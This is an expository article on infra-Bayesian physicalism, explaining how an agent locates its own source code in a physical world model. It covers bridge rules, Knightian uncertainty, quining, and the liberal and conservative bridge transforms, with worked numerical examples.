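# The Agent's Own Source Code in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism

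## Background: agents, computations and worst-case beliefs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how a rational agent could model a universe that contains the agent itself. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alexander Appel published it in November 2021. It belongs to agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that tries to define agents, beliefs and goals precisely. Most formal theories of agency start by separating the agent from everything else. This theory instead starts with a single universe and a set of programs that includes the agent's own source code. The agent locates itself by considering whether the universe runs that code and on what inputs.

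### Cartesian agents and bridge rules

The picture with two boxes is called *Cartesian*, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. The agent sends out actions and receives observations, and nothing else passes between it and the environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

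The standard mathematical example is AIXI, an idealized agent due to Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, each written as a program q that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. It discards the programs that fail to reproduce what it has seen so far and gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. It then takes the action with the highest weighted reward, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards. The weights are a version of Occam's razor, because a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot appear inside any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind "dualistic", since the agent and its environment are made of different stuff.

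The program q for our own universe cannot consist of the laws of physics alone, because those laws describe fields or particles, while q has to output the pixel values of a particular camera. AIXI's hypothesis must also include a *bridge rule*, which locates the agent in the physical world, translates the state of the fields there into observations, and translates the agent's actions back into movements of matter. Kosoy told Daniel Filan, in episode 14 of his interview podcast AXRP, that this translation is "something monstrous" beside the elegant equations, and all of its length counts against the true hypothesis.

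Kosoy and Appel argue that the difficulty of learning something can grow much faster than its length, at least for an agent that has to act. This is their answer to the objection that a bridge rule takes perhaps a few thousand bits, so a learner of AIXI's type needs only a comparable number of wrong predictions to find it. In a game that rewards the agent only for entering the right password of n binary digits, for example, the number of attempts grows like 2^n, which is about a million for n = 20. The argument is stronger for practical algorithms than for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power.

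The more serious complaint is that a Cartesian agent treats some implausible hypotheses as simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black, which ordinary physics plus a bridge rule can explain. A rival hypothesis says that physics is ordinary until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then changes. No physicist would take this seriously, but "all the pixels are black" is a very short condition in the language of the agent's own inputs. If the additional clause takes 20 bits (an invented figure), the rival starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Nothing the agent sees before the towel lands can lower this ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. There are also many such rivals, one for each short way of altering the laws,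 and their weights add up.

If the same clause were written in terms of particles, it would have to specify one camera among all the matter in the universe and define its pixels. If this took 1,000 bits, the clause's relative weight would be 2^(−1000), which is negligible. The 2025 revision of the theory, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, calls this the "problem of privilege" and gives it as the main reason for developing the theory.

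Kosoy also objects that a Cartesian agent cannot favour a theory for explaining why the agent exists, as people rightly do when they count it in favour of evolution that it explains why creatures like us exist. The agent's existence is built into the form of every hypothesis it has. Events before its first observation have meaning for it only as a way to predict later observations.

### The proposal

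MIRI calls the task of doing without the Cartesian boundary *naturalized induction*. According to Kosoy, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made an earlier attempt at it, but their approach had its own problems and they did not develop it much further.

She and Appel have the agent describe the world impartially and then look in it for its own program. A hypothesis in their theory describes the physical universe, with no special place for anyone's camera or motors, and relates it to the outputs of programs. The agent knows its own source code. For each hypothesis, it asks whether the universe runs that code, and on which inputs. Those inputs are what it should expect to observe if the hypothesis is true. If the universe never runs the code, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis. A single mathematical operation, the bridge transform, carries out this search for every hypothesis, so none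 needs its own bridge rule. The towel then stops being a problem, because a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when this camera goes dark must first define the camera in terms of those laws, and that definition makes the hypothesis more complex.

### Actions, histories and destinies

Actions and observations still appear in the theory, as the outputs and inputs of the agent's program. Let A be a finite set of actions, O a finite set of observations, and N the time horizon, which is the number of actions the agent takes. A *history* is a sequence of actions and observations that is either empty or ends with an observation, and that leaves at least one action still to come. A *destiny* is a full sequence up to the horizon, ending with an action. The set of histories is H = (A×O)^(<N), and the set of destinies is D = (A×O)^(N−1) × A.

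In a small example adapted from Kosoy, the agent can raise its left or right hand, it can see a red or green room, and N = 2. It acts, sees a room, and acts again. The five histories are the empty one and the four combinations of a hand and a colour. There are eight destinies, since either hand may follow each of those four combinations. A *policy* π assigns an action to every history, so there are 2^5 = 32 policies. The agent's source code, written G, is a program that computes one of them.

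A policy assigns an action even to histories that cannot arise from following it. For example, if π's first action is to raise the left hand, π still assigns an action to the history "right hand, red room". Much of the later argument about the agent's code concerns actions assigned to such histories.

The finite horizon is a simplification, as are the finite sets throughout the 2021 theory. Other work on infra-Bayesianism usually assumes an infinite horizon, so a destiny is an infinite sequence. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defends the infinite horizon as the more realistic assumption for agents in an open world.

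### Programs and physical states

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A *computational universe* y assigns an output from Σ to each program in R. The set of all computational universes is Γ = Σ^R, so it has 2^k elements when R contains k programs and Σ contains two outputs.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* contains two questions that can serve as example programs. P tests whether 13,872,901,381 is prime and outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. Q works out the colour of one square in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose squares change colour by fixed rules, a million steps after a given starting position. It outputs 1 for black and 0 for white. Suppose the physical world contains a screen that displays P's output, but nothing that displays Q's.

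| Computational universe | Output of P | Output of Q | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the four rows is mathematically possible, but an agent that has not done the calculations cannot tell which one. Γ represents this ignorance. Programs that never halt need no separate treatment. Each y assigns them a fictitious output, which is harmless because no physical event could contradict it.

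The last column concerns physics. Φ is the set of physical states, each of which is an entire history of the universe, not a snapshot. Here Φ has two members, screen 0 and screen 1. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so the states may be histories of quantum fields in one hypothesis and of cells on a grid in another. For a two-by-two grid whose cells are each black or white at each of three time steps, Φ would have 2^12 = 4,096 members.

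A *physicalist hypothesis* Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. The example has eight possible pairs of a computational universe and a screen. Θ admits the four in the table and excludes the others, such as y₁ with screen 1. An agent with this hypothesis who reads a 1 on the screen can conclude that the number is prime, but learns nothing about Q. Kosoy calls such a link between computation and physics entanglement. She told Filan that the theory would not work without it, because entanglement is what reveals which programs the universe is running.

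### Worst-case beliefs

So far Θ only sorts pairs into possible and impossible. A Bayesian would also assign a probability, perhaps a quarter, to each row of the table. Kosoy and Appel allow the agent to leave these probabilities unspecified. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty expressed as a set of probability distributions, with no weights on the distributions.

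Bayesian learning has good guarantees when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world is too small to ensure this, since a complete model of the world would have to contain a complete model of the agent. In an earlier episode, Kosoy explained the obstacle to Filan with a paradox. Nobody can reliably tell you what you are about to do, because you may listen to the prediction and do the opposite. *Infra-Bayesianism*, the older theory on which physicalism rests, therefore lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits in which the even bits follow a rule and the odd bits follow no rule the agent could compute. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and if these are wrong, they can spoil its conclusions about the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can avoid this by using the set of all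 distributions that obey the rule for the even bits as its hypothesis.

An agent might believe that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose its loss is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so that the expected loss equals the probability of heads, p. The agent uses the worst case, p = 0.6, which gives an expected loss of 0.6. If the loss is instead 1 on tails and 0 on heads, the worst case is p = 0.3, and the expected loss is 0.7. These two expected losses add up to 1.3, whereas under any single distribution they would add up to 1.

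Suppose the agent must now choose between a certain loss of 0.5 and the coin with its loss on heads. Someone who averaged evenly over the interval would expect a loss of 0.45 from the coin and take it. The infra-Bayesian agent compares 0.5 with the coin's worst-case expected loss of 0.6 and takes the certain loss. If p is in fact 0.3, the coin would have been the better choice. But the agent gets a bound on its expected loss that holds for every p in the interval, which the average of 0.45 does not provide.

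The sets in the theory must be convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Adding mixtures to a set does not change its worst-case expected loss, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between those of the two members.

One further generalization looks like a technicality at first. The members of Θ need not be full probability distributions. A *contribution* θ on a set X gives each element a number θ(x) ≥ 0, and the total, its mass, may be anything up to 1. Writing the coin's outcomes in the order heads, tails, (0.6, 0.4) is an ordinary distribution, while (0.3, 0.2) is a contribution of mass 0.5 with expected loss 0.3. An *ultradistribution* is a closed convex set of contributions that includes, along with any member, everything smaller than it, and that has at least one member of mass 1. Its expected loss is

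Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x)L(x).

As long as losses are never negative, the smaller contributions cannot raise the maximum, and the coin still comes out at 0.6.

The smaller contributions matter when the agent supposes something, such as that a fair coin lands heads. A Bayesian discards tails and scales the remaining 0.5 up to 1. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, as Kosoy described it to Filan, the agent keeps only the contributions that put no mass on tails, without rescaling them. These are (h, 0) for every h up to 0.5. If heads has a loss of 1, the worst expected loss is therefore 0.5, compared with 1 for the Bayesian. The missing mass counts as if it had gone to an outcome with no loss.

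In the extreme case, we suppose that the coin lands heads under a hypothesis in which it always lands tails. The only contribution left is the zero measure (0, 0), whose expected loss is 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0. (Strictly, a set with no member of mass 1 is an *ultracontribution*.) Zero is the lowest possible loss, so an agent that minimizes loss will favour any option that its hypothesis rules out. If a hypothesis fixed the output of the agent's code in advance, every other course of action would appear to have zero loss. Hypotheses in this theory therefore have to leave the agent's own outputs open, which they do through Knightian uncertainty.

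The agent still uses ordinary probability across hypotheses. Its prior gives each hypothesis a weight, and the agent uses these weights to average their worst-case losses. With equal weights on the coin above and on a second coin known to land heads with probability 0.2, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Kosoy wants the prior to favour simple hypotheses. She and Appel did not define such a prior in 2021, though she has sketched how one might adapt the standard Bayesian construction.

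Before observing anything, the agent then selects a policy with the lowest expected loss, so Kosoy calls the formalism updateless. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Demski and Garrabrant credit to Wei Dai in 2009, is the view that an agent should follow the policy that is best according to its prior, rather than update on what it observes and then choose the action that looks best.

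## How the agent's source code enters its model of the world

An agent that selects a policy needs a model in which its choice makes a difference. Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses contain only physical states and the outputs of programs, so the agent has to appear as one of those programs.

### Actions as outputs of programs

For each history h, the agent can ask what G does on h. G with h already filled in is a program that needs no further input, and it can belong to R on the same terms as the primality test P. The one difficulty is that all programs in R share the output alphabet Σ. If Σ contains just 0 and 1, a single output cannot distinguish more than two actions. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent the question by M programs, each of which computes one symbol of the answer. They write ⌜G(h)⌝ for this tuple of programs, and a decoding map, dec, turns the M symbols back into an action. In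 a computational universe y, the agent's action on h is

G^y(h) = dec(y(r₁), …, y(r_M)), where ⌜G(h)⌝ = (r₁, …, r_M).

A robot that can move north, east, south or west needs two bits to name its four actions, so M = 2. Let dec send 00 to north, 01 to east, 10 to south and 11 to west, and let h be the history "moved north, saw a red room". If y assigns 1 to the first program in ⌜G(h)⌝ and 0 to the second, then G^y(h) is south. In a computational universe where both outputs are 1, the robot moves west. With only three actions, two of the bit strings would name the same action, which the definition allows.

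Suppose the robot acts twice and sees a red or green room in between. It has nine histories, the empty one and the 4 × 2 = 8 combinations of a move and a colour, so its code contributes 18 programs to R. If R contains nothing else, Γ has 2^18 = 262,144 members. There are also 4^9 = 262,144 policies, and each computational universe corresponds to exactly one of them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mentions toy examples of this sort, in which Γ covers only the agent's responses to its inputs. Adding the programs P and Q from the earlier example, which concern the prime number and the Game of Life, gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 computational universes. Each policy now corresponds to four of them, which differ only in the outputs of P and Q.

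A hypothesis Θ can connect these programs to physics just as it connected P to a screen. If the physical states include the robot's position, Θ can pair the computational universes where G^y(h) is south with the physical histories where the robot turns south after seeing the red room.

Other programs can enter Γ in the same way. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists examples of computations that Γ might cover. One is the response of a detailed program for someone's neurons to a given sensory input. Another is the response of one version of ChatGPT to a query when all its random bits are 0. The random bits have to be fixed because y assigns a single output to each program.

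### The code, its actual policy and the alternatives

G is a text, and Kosoy and Appel write G* for the policy it computes, meaning the function one would get by running G on every history. The output of G* on a history h is a mathematical fact, like whether a certain number is prime. A candidate policy π can be any function from histories to actions. The robot has 262,144 candidates, and one of them is G*.

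Suppose G* moves the robot north on the empty history, and the agent, while still deliberating, considers moving east. It keeps the text of G fixed rather than imagining a different program. It then considers the computational universes in which the first of the two programs for the empty history outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. These universes are mathematically impossible, because both programs actually output 0. The agent can still reason about them because it has not yet worked out what G outputs.

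Two programs may also compute the same policy, one by a long search and the other by looking up actions in a table. They have the same G* but different source code, and each contributes its own entries to R. An agent therefore cannot find itself in a hypothesis by knowing only its policy.

### Where the agent has a special role

The agent's code matters most in the counterfactuals. To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps the cases in which the outputs of its code G agree with π, either on every history or, in the fair version, only on histories that count as real memories. G is the only program on which it imposes a policy this way. The loss function can also refer to G. An agent needs such a loss to maximize its own happiness, but not to maximize Alice's.

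G has no special place in the physical states and laws, and the machine that runs it is a physical object like any other. R must contain the agent's programs, but this is a weak requirement, since any R that includes all programs up to a sufficient length meets it.

Two agents with different code could therefore use the same hypothesis unchanged. Each would look for its own program and vary that program's outputs when comparing policies. AIXI agents cannot share hypotheses this way, because each hypothesis describes the world as a source of inputs for one particular agent.

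### How a program obtains its own text

The agent needs the text of its own program to look for that program in a hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they are assuming the agent has this text, and point out that modal decision theory made the same assumption. That theory studies agents that search for proofs about what follows if their own program outputs a given action. The precedent gives the assumption some support, but a better defence is that a program can always be written so that it has access to its own text.

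A program cannot simply store a copy of its whole text, because the copy would have to include a copy of itself, and so on without end. *Quining*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, avoids the regress by storing a template and rebuilding the full text from it. This line of Python prints itself:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The string s is a template for the whole line, where `%r` marks a gap for a quoted string and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The command `print(s%s)` puts the template, in quotation marks, into its own gap, which reproduces the original line. An agent would use the rebuilt text as data instead of printing it. It could insert each history into the text to obtain the programs ⌜G(h)⌝ and look for them in its hypotheses. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that this works for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input.

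G can choose an action by holding its own text fixed, evaluating every candidate policy π, and outputting the action of the best one. Kosoy and Appel sketch such an agent, which quines and then searches through policies by brute force. The search is not circular, because evaluating π requires the text of G but never G*. G cannot find its output by running itself on its current history, because each run would start another and none would finish.

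Quining works only for a program of finite length. AIXI is uncomputable, so its source code would be infinitely long, as Kosoy pointed out to Filan. This is a problem for the suggestion that a Cartesian agent might discover physicalism by itself, as one more hypothesis about its environment, because the hypothesis would have to contain the agent's source code and so would be infinitely complex for AIXI. Kosoy allowed for exceptions if an agent can experiment with a computer that can run a short version of the agent's code. Her toy example is an AIXI whose computer can solve the halting problem, since AIXI is a short program on such a machine.

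Kosoy argued in a later comment that the theory needs no extension to cover agents that, like people, don't know their own source code. When the theory is used to give advice, the advice is to follow a procedure that quines, and this procedure has access to its own text even if the person following it doesn't know how their brain works. When the theory is used to describe an agent, only whoever is describing the agent needs to know its code.

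The answer about advice assumes that the person actually carries out the procedure. If they do, the physical world depends on the procedure's outputs through their brain, so a search for its text can succeed. Someone who follows the procedure only roughly is running a different program, and it is unclear from Kosoy's argument how far the advice still applies to them.

In the same comment, Kosoy notes that quines are not unique. One decision procedure can have several self-referring texts, each of which looks for itself, so the theory can give more than one recommendation for the same problem. She thinks this might help with certain puzzles in which an agent following updateless decision theory does worse than one following causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. An agent built on one quine might lose in such a puzzle while an agent built on another does as well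 as the causal agent.

### Changing the code

Because G is a fixed text, the theory clearly distinguishes the agent from any program that replaces it. If one of the robot's actions installs new software, G′, the machine then runs G′, and the universe stops running G on later histories unless a copy of G is running elsewhere. G′ is another program, which R may also contain, so the agent can compare possible successors as it compares the results of any other action.

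Kosoy told Filan that modifying an agent can be viewed as a special case of destroying it. A Cartesian model has trouble with both, because it assumes a permanent boundary between agent and environment. An agent that cares only about the universe running G would see no difference between an upgrade and a shutdown, unless the new software still computed what G computes.

Kosoy thinks that an infra-Bayesian agent with a computer for running experiments can already reason about building an agent smarter than itself, so she does not claim that studying self-improvement requires physicalism. She calls this set-up Turing reinforcement learning. She expects physicalism to help with questions whose answers depend on the agent's prior, such as those about bridge rules.

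### Why the agent leaves its own output open

In reply to a reader, Kosoy wrote that ordinary probability theory would not be enough for infra-Bayesian physicalism. An agent that knows its code but not its output could express its ignorance as a probability distribution. But without Knightian uncertainty, she wrote, the theory could no longer be used to determine which programs the universe runs, and its counterfactuals would become meaningless.

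The trouble with running programs comes from how the bridge transform determines that a program is *not* running. It must be possible to change the program's output, with the physical state held fixed, and stay within the hypothesis. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and nothing in the world depends on the answer. Under complete Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis contains every distribution over the two outputs. Changing the output gives another distribution in the hypothesis, so the program can count as unrealized, as it should.

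If the set is replaced with the single distribution (0.5, 0.5), setting the output to 0 in every case gives (1, 0), which the hypothesis does not contain. So no contribution of mass 1 can put any weight on the program being unrealized, even though nothing in the world depends on the program. Contributions of mass up to 0.5 still pass the test, because (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both fit under (0.5, 0.5). If the agent is certain of the output, as with 2 + 2, no positive mass passes, and the universe counts as running the program whatever it contains. Kosoy writes that on Bayesian hypotheses "more or less, all programs are always running". The agent then cannot work out what to expect by searching for histories that run G, because nearly all of them count as running it.

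*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the 2025 revision, includes a related requirement in its definition of a hypothesis. Under this definition, a hypothesis cannot include the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes 7 × 9. By the same rule, it cannot specify what G does on a history if the universe never runs G on that history.

The counterfactuals fail for a different reason. As in the coin example, the agent keeps only the contributions compatible with the supposition and does not rescale them. Suppose the robot acts just once and has the losses below, and that a hypothesis gives probability 0.97 to its moving north. (All the numbers are invented.)

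| Action | Loss if G outputs it | Probability that G outputs it | Loss under the single distribution, not rescaled | Loss under Knightian uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.194 | 0.2 |
| East | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| South | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| West | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.8 |

North is the best action, but it appears worst under the single distribution because the agent expects to choose it. The agent would therefore move south, which it had considered very unlikely. Under Knightian uncertainty, the set contains a full distribution for each action, in which G is certain to output that action. No probability mass is lost, and the agent moves north.

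If a hypothesis gives an action probability 0, that action gets zero loss, like anything else the hypothesis rules out. Infra-Bayesians call this outcome "Nirvana". In the two-step example, a single distribution that gave positive probability to a hundred policies would send the other 262,044 to Nirvana. A uniform distribution over policies would preserve their ranking, since it would shrink all the losses by the same factor, but it would still make unrealized programs look realized.

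The 2025 requirement alone does not rule out Nirvana. It permits a hypothesis on which G certainly moves north, provided that the universe runs G. Every other action then has zero loss. The agent's prior must also favour hypotheses that leave G's behaviour open.

An agent is also unlikely to have the right distribution over its own behaviour, because it cannot hold a complete model of itself. Kosoy put this in computational terms on AXRP (2021), saying that the agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent.

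### Agents that predict themselves with probabilities

Some Bayesians assign probabilities to their own actions and avoid Nirvana by dividing each action's loss term by the action's probability. For east, dividing 0.009 by 0.01 gives the correct loss of 0.9. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that reason this way.

Meulemans and colleagues' agent has a Bayesian mixture of "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions, its observations and its rewards. The agent updates the mixture after each action and each observation. To choose an action optimally, it uses the mixture's predictions of what would follow each option and ignores the prediction of its own choice. Every action must have positive probability after every history, a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty". This is easy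 to meet, for instance by including one universe in which everything happens uniformly at random. Kosoy's point about counterfactuals therefore applies to the infra-Bayesian way of supposing something, but not to every agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions.

Rescaling can make an unlikely hypothesis dominate the agent's predictions. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to a universe in which it moves east with probability 0.001, and weight 0.01 to the random universe, in which it moves east with probability 0.25. If it assumes that it moves east, the weight of the random universe rises to 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.00099), or about 72 per cent. Its estimate of what lies to the east then comes mainly from a hypothesis that it included to keep the mathematics well defined. A physicalist agent avoids this problem because considering an action does not change the weights of its hypotheses.

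Meulemans and colleagues see an advantage in treating actions as evidence about the world. They discuss the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their agent can cooperate because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A physicalist agent can reach the same result without treating its action as evidence. If both players have the same history, both moves are the output of G on that history, so supposing that G cooperates means supposing that both players cooperate.

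The Bayesian approach clearly has stronger proven results. If the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, including its predictions of the agent's own actions. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she and Appel had not proved any loss bounds for their agents.

But the condition for convergence is hard to satisfy. The true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on the mixture, so adding the agent to the mixture changes the agent. Meulemans and colleagues describe Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter proposed at about the same time and which does not meet the condition. It predicts both actions and observations with a single mixture of the kind AIXI uses, and the mixture cannot represent the resulting agent. This is a particular case of the obstacle Kosoy described. Meulemans and colleagues overcome it with idealized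 devices. One is a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. They also construct a predictor that can reason about programs that use the predictor itself.

Kosoy and Appel instead use hypotheses that don't specify which action the agent will choose. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues briefly for this choice, warning that averaging over hypotheses may be a mistake when the environment responds to the agent's policy or when the hypotheses may all be wrong. The warning is strongest when the mixture omits the true universe. When the mixture includes it, the Bayesian agent has a convergence guarantee, while the infra-Bayesian agent may give up good opportunities by preparing for the worst case.

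The two theories also define a universe differently. For Meulemans and colleagues, a universe is a probability distribution over one agent's actions, observations and rewards, so it describes everything from that agent's point of view. A law of physics that changes when all the camera's pixels go black is still a simple hypothesis in this language. An agent that uses Kosoy and Appel's method to find its own code in an impartial description of physics needs the bridge transform, which requires Knightian uncertainty. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues need neither, because they never ask which programs the physical world runs.

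## When the agent's code counts as being run

Under Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform, a universe is running a program if something physical would have to change for the program's output to be different. Otherwise, the universe need not be running it.

Suppose G faces a single history and can output "press" or "wait", and the physical world consists of one lamp. If the lamp is on exactly when G outputs "press", the output couldn't change without the lamp changing too, so this universe runs G. If the lamp follows a timer, its state is compatible with either output and is no evidence that G runs anywhere. The dependence can come from a chip, a brain or a person working through G with pencil and paper, but a disk that stores the text of G doesn't count if nothing ever executes the text.

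### Manifest facts

The bridge transform expresses the answer as a set α of computational universes, called the manifest facts. The physical world does not distinguish between the universes in α, which always include the correct one, y. A program is realized when it has the same output in every member of α. In the lamp example, Γ has two members, which we can also call "press" and "wait". If G outputs "press", α is {press} when the universe runs G and {press, wait} when it doesn't.

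With more than two possible outputs, a universe can depend on only part of an answer. Suppose the code of the robot from the earlier example outputs south, encoded as 10, and the only physical trace of this is a motor that reads the first bit. West, encoded as 11, has the same first bit, so α is {south, west}. Only the program for the first bit is realized. If the only trace is instead a circuit that checks whether the two bits differ, α is {east, south}, since east is encoded as 01. Neither bit's program is realized, but the universe still depends on whether the bits differ. A list of running programs would leave out this dependence, which is why the theory uses sets of computational universes.

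### The definition

A physicalist hypothesis Θ concerns pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state from Φ. Its bridge transform, Br(Θ), concerns triples (y, α, x). Let 2^Γ be the set of all subsets of Γ, and let elΓ be the set of pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. By Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, a contribution θ on Γ × 2^Γ × Φ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ. In words, θ gives positive mass only to triples in which y belongs to α.
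2. For every function s: Γ → Γ, pr χ (s × id)₊θ ∈ Θ. Here (s × id)₊ replaces each y with s(y) and leaves α and x alone, χ deletes the triples whose new y lies outside α, and pr drops α and adds up the mass on each pair (y, x). What remains must be a member of Θ.

A triple with α = {press, wait} represents the claim that G could have output either action with the lamp in the same state. The second condition checks this claim by switching the output and comparing the result with Θ. If α is {press}, switching to "wait" deletes the triple, so there is nothing to check. When s changes nothing, the condition requires θ without its α to be in Θ. Kosoy and Appel also prove that dropping α from all of Br(Θ) gives back Θ, so the transform adds beliefs about running programs without changing the agent's original beliefs.

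They write that this reading did not lead them to the definition, which they justify mostly by its mathematical properties. The requirement that s range over every function is the part most open to question. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a toy agent in a quantum world, describes this requirement as concise but not fully principled. A computational universe is a list of outputs for separate programs, and an arbitrary s ignores that structure. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the 2025 revision, says that finding a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy is an open problem.

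### A lamp that depends on G only partly

Physical dependence is often a matter of probability. Suppose the lamp's wiring is unreliable, and the hypothesis leaves G's output open but gives these probabilities for the lamp:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| G outputs "press" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| G outputs "wait" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is ½(|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5. By Proposition 2.6, the highest probability that a program with two possible outputs is unrealized is 1 minus this distance. The probability that the universe does not run G is therefore at most 0.5.

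The bound follows from the second condition. Suppose G outputs "press", and let u_on and u_off be the mass on triples with α = {press, wait} in which the lamp is on or off, respectively. Switching the output to "wait" keeps this mass and doesn't change the lamp, so the mass can't exceed the distribution for "wait". That gives u_on ≤ 0.2 and u_off ≤ 0.8. It also can't exceed the distribution for "press", which gives u_on ≤ 0.7 and u_off ≤ 0.3. The total is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, the sum of the last row of the table. The other half of the probability is on triples with the lamp on and α = {press}.

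A loose wire could produce these numbers. Suppose that half the time the lamp comes on with probability 0.4 regardless of G's output, and the other half it comes on if G outputs "press" and stays off if G outputs "wait". The probability that it is on is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 for "press" and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2 for "wait". In any mechanism that fits the table, the lamp must depend on G at least half the time. If the lamp is perfectly reliable, the distance is 1 and the universe certainly runs G. The distance is 0 for the lamp on a timer, and the universe may not run G at all.

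The agent has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then average the results. Kosoy and Appel show why with two hypotheses about a program that outputs 0 or 1. In one, a screen displays the output, and in the other, it displays the opposite. Each hypothesis implies that the universe runs the program. But if the agent first mixes them half and half, the screen is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever the output, so the mixture is compatible with the program not running. Averaging afterwards also lets each hypothesis keep its own set of physical states, because the agent can discard the physical state x once it has α.

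### Why the original transform never rules a program out

For the unreliable lamp, 0.5 is only an upper limit on the probability that G is unrealized, because the lamp's behaviour is also compatible with a universe that certainly runs G. If a triple has α = {press, wait} and "press" as the output, shrinking α to {press} gives a new triple that still passes the test, because the switch to "wait" now deletes the new triple. The same argument works for any program, so Br(Θ) always includes the possibility that the universe runs every program.

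This means the probability that the universe runs G can be as high as 1, and the probability that it doesn't can be as high as 0.5. These upper limits add up to more than 1, like the worst-case losses on the coin in the earlier example. The second limit is the informative one, because a low limit on the probability that the universe doesn't run G is evidence that it does.

Kosoy and Appel accept this asymmetry because a hypothesis may leave out detail. Suppose a closer look at the timer lamp shows a tiny current in its base that flows only when G outputs "press". A hypothesis that includes the current implies that the universe certainly runs G. If the coarser hypothesis, which mentions only the bulb, had ruled out G running, the two would contradict each other even though both describe the bulb correctly. The original transform prevents such contradictions because narrowing a hypothesis,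 or moving to a more detailed set of physical states, can only narrow the agent's beliefs about which programs are running. Some details leave the beliefs about G unchanged, such as a random flicker whenever the lamp is on.

The agent can never rule out that more programs are running, so the 2021 theory works only with losses that don't increase when the universe runs more programs. This restriction on what the agent can value, called the *monotonicity principle*, was the reason for the 2025 revision.

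### The conservative bridge transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* credits Kosoy with its mathematics. It calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and defines a "conservative" one, CBr, which starts from only the maximal members of Br(Θ). A member is maximal if enlarging its sets α or adding mass never yields another member. Roughly, under these members the universe runs no more than the hypothesis requires. The definition then applies every replacement s to the maximal members, deleting triples as before, and adds all mixtures, limits and smaller contributions so that the result is again an ultracontribution.

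For the unreliable lamp, every full probability distribution in the result assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to G being unrealized. For the lamp on a timer, the conservative transform implies that the universe definitely does not run G. The agent's loss can then increase when the universe runs more programs, so the monotonicity principle no longer applies.

The cost is that a narrower hypothesis can now lead to beliefs that the wider one excluded. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives an example with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. The hypothesis ⊤ leaves open which of the two is correct, while the narrower hypothesis Ξ specifies that it is 1. The table gives the pairs (y, α) that each transform allows:

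| Hypothesis | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | (1, {1}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Ξ | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

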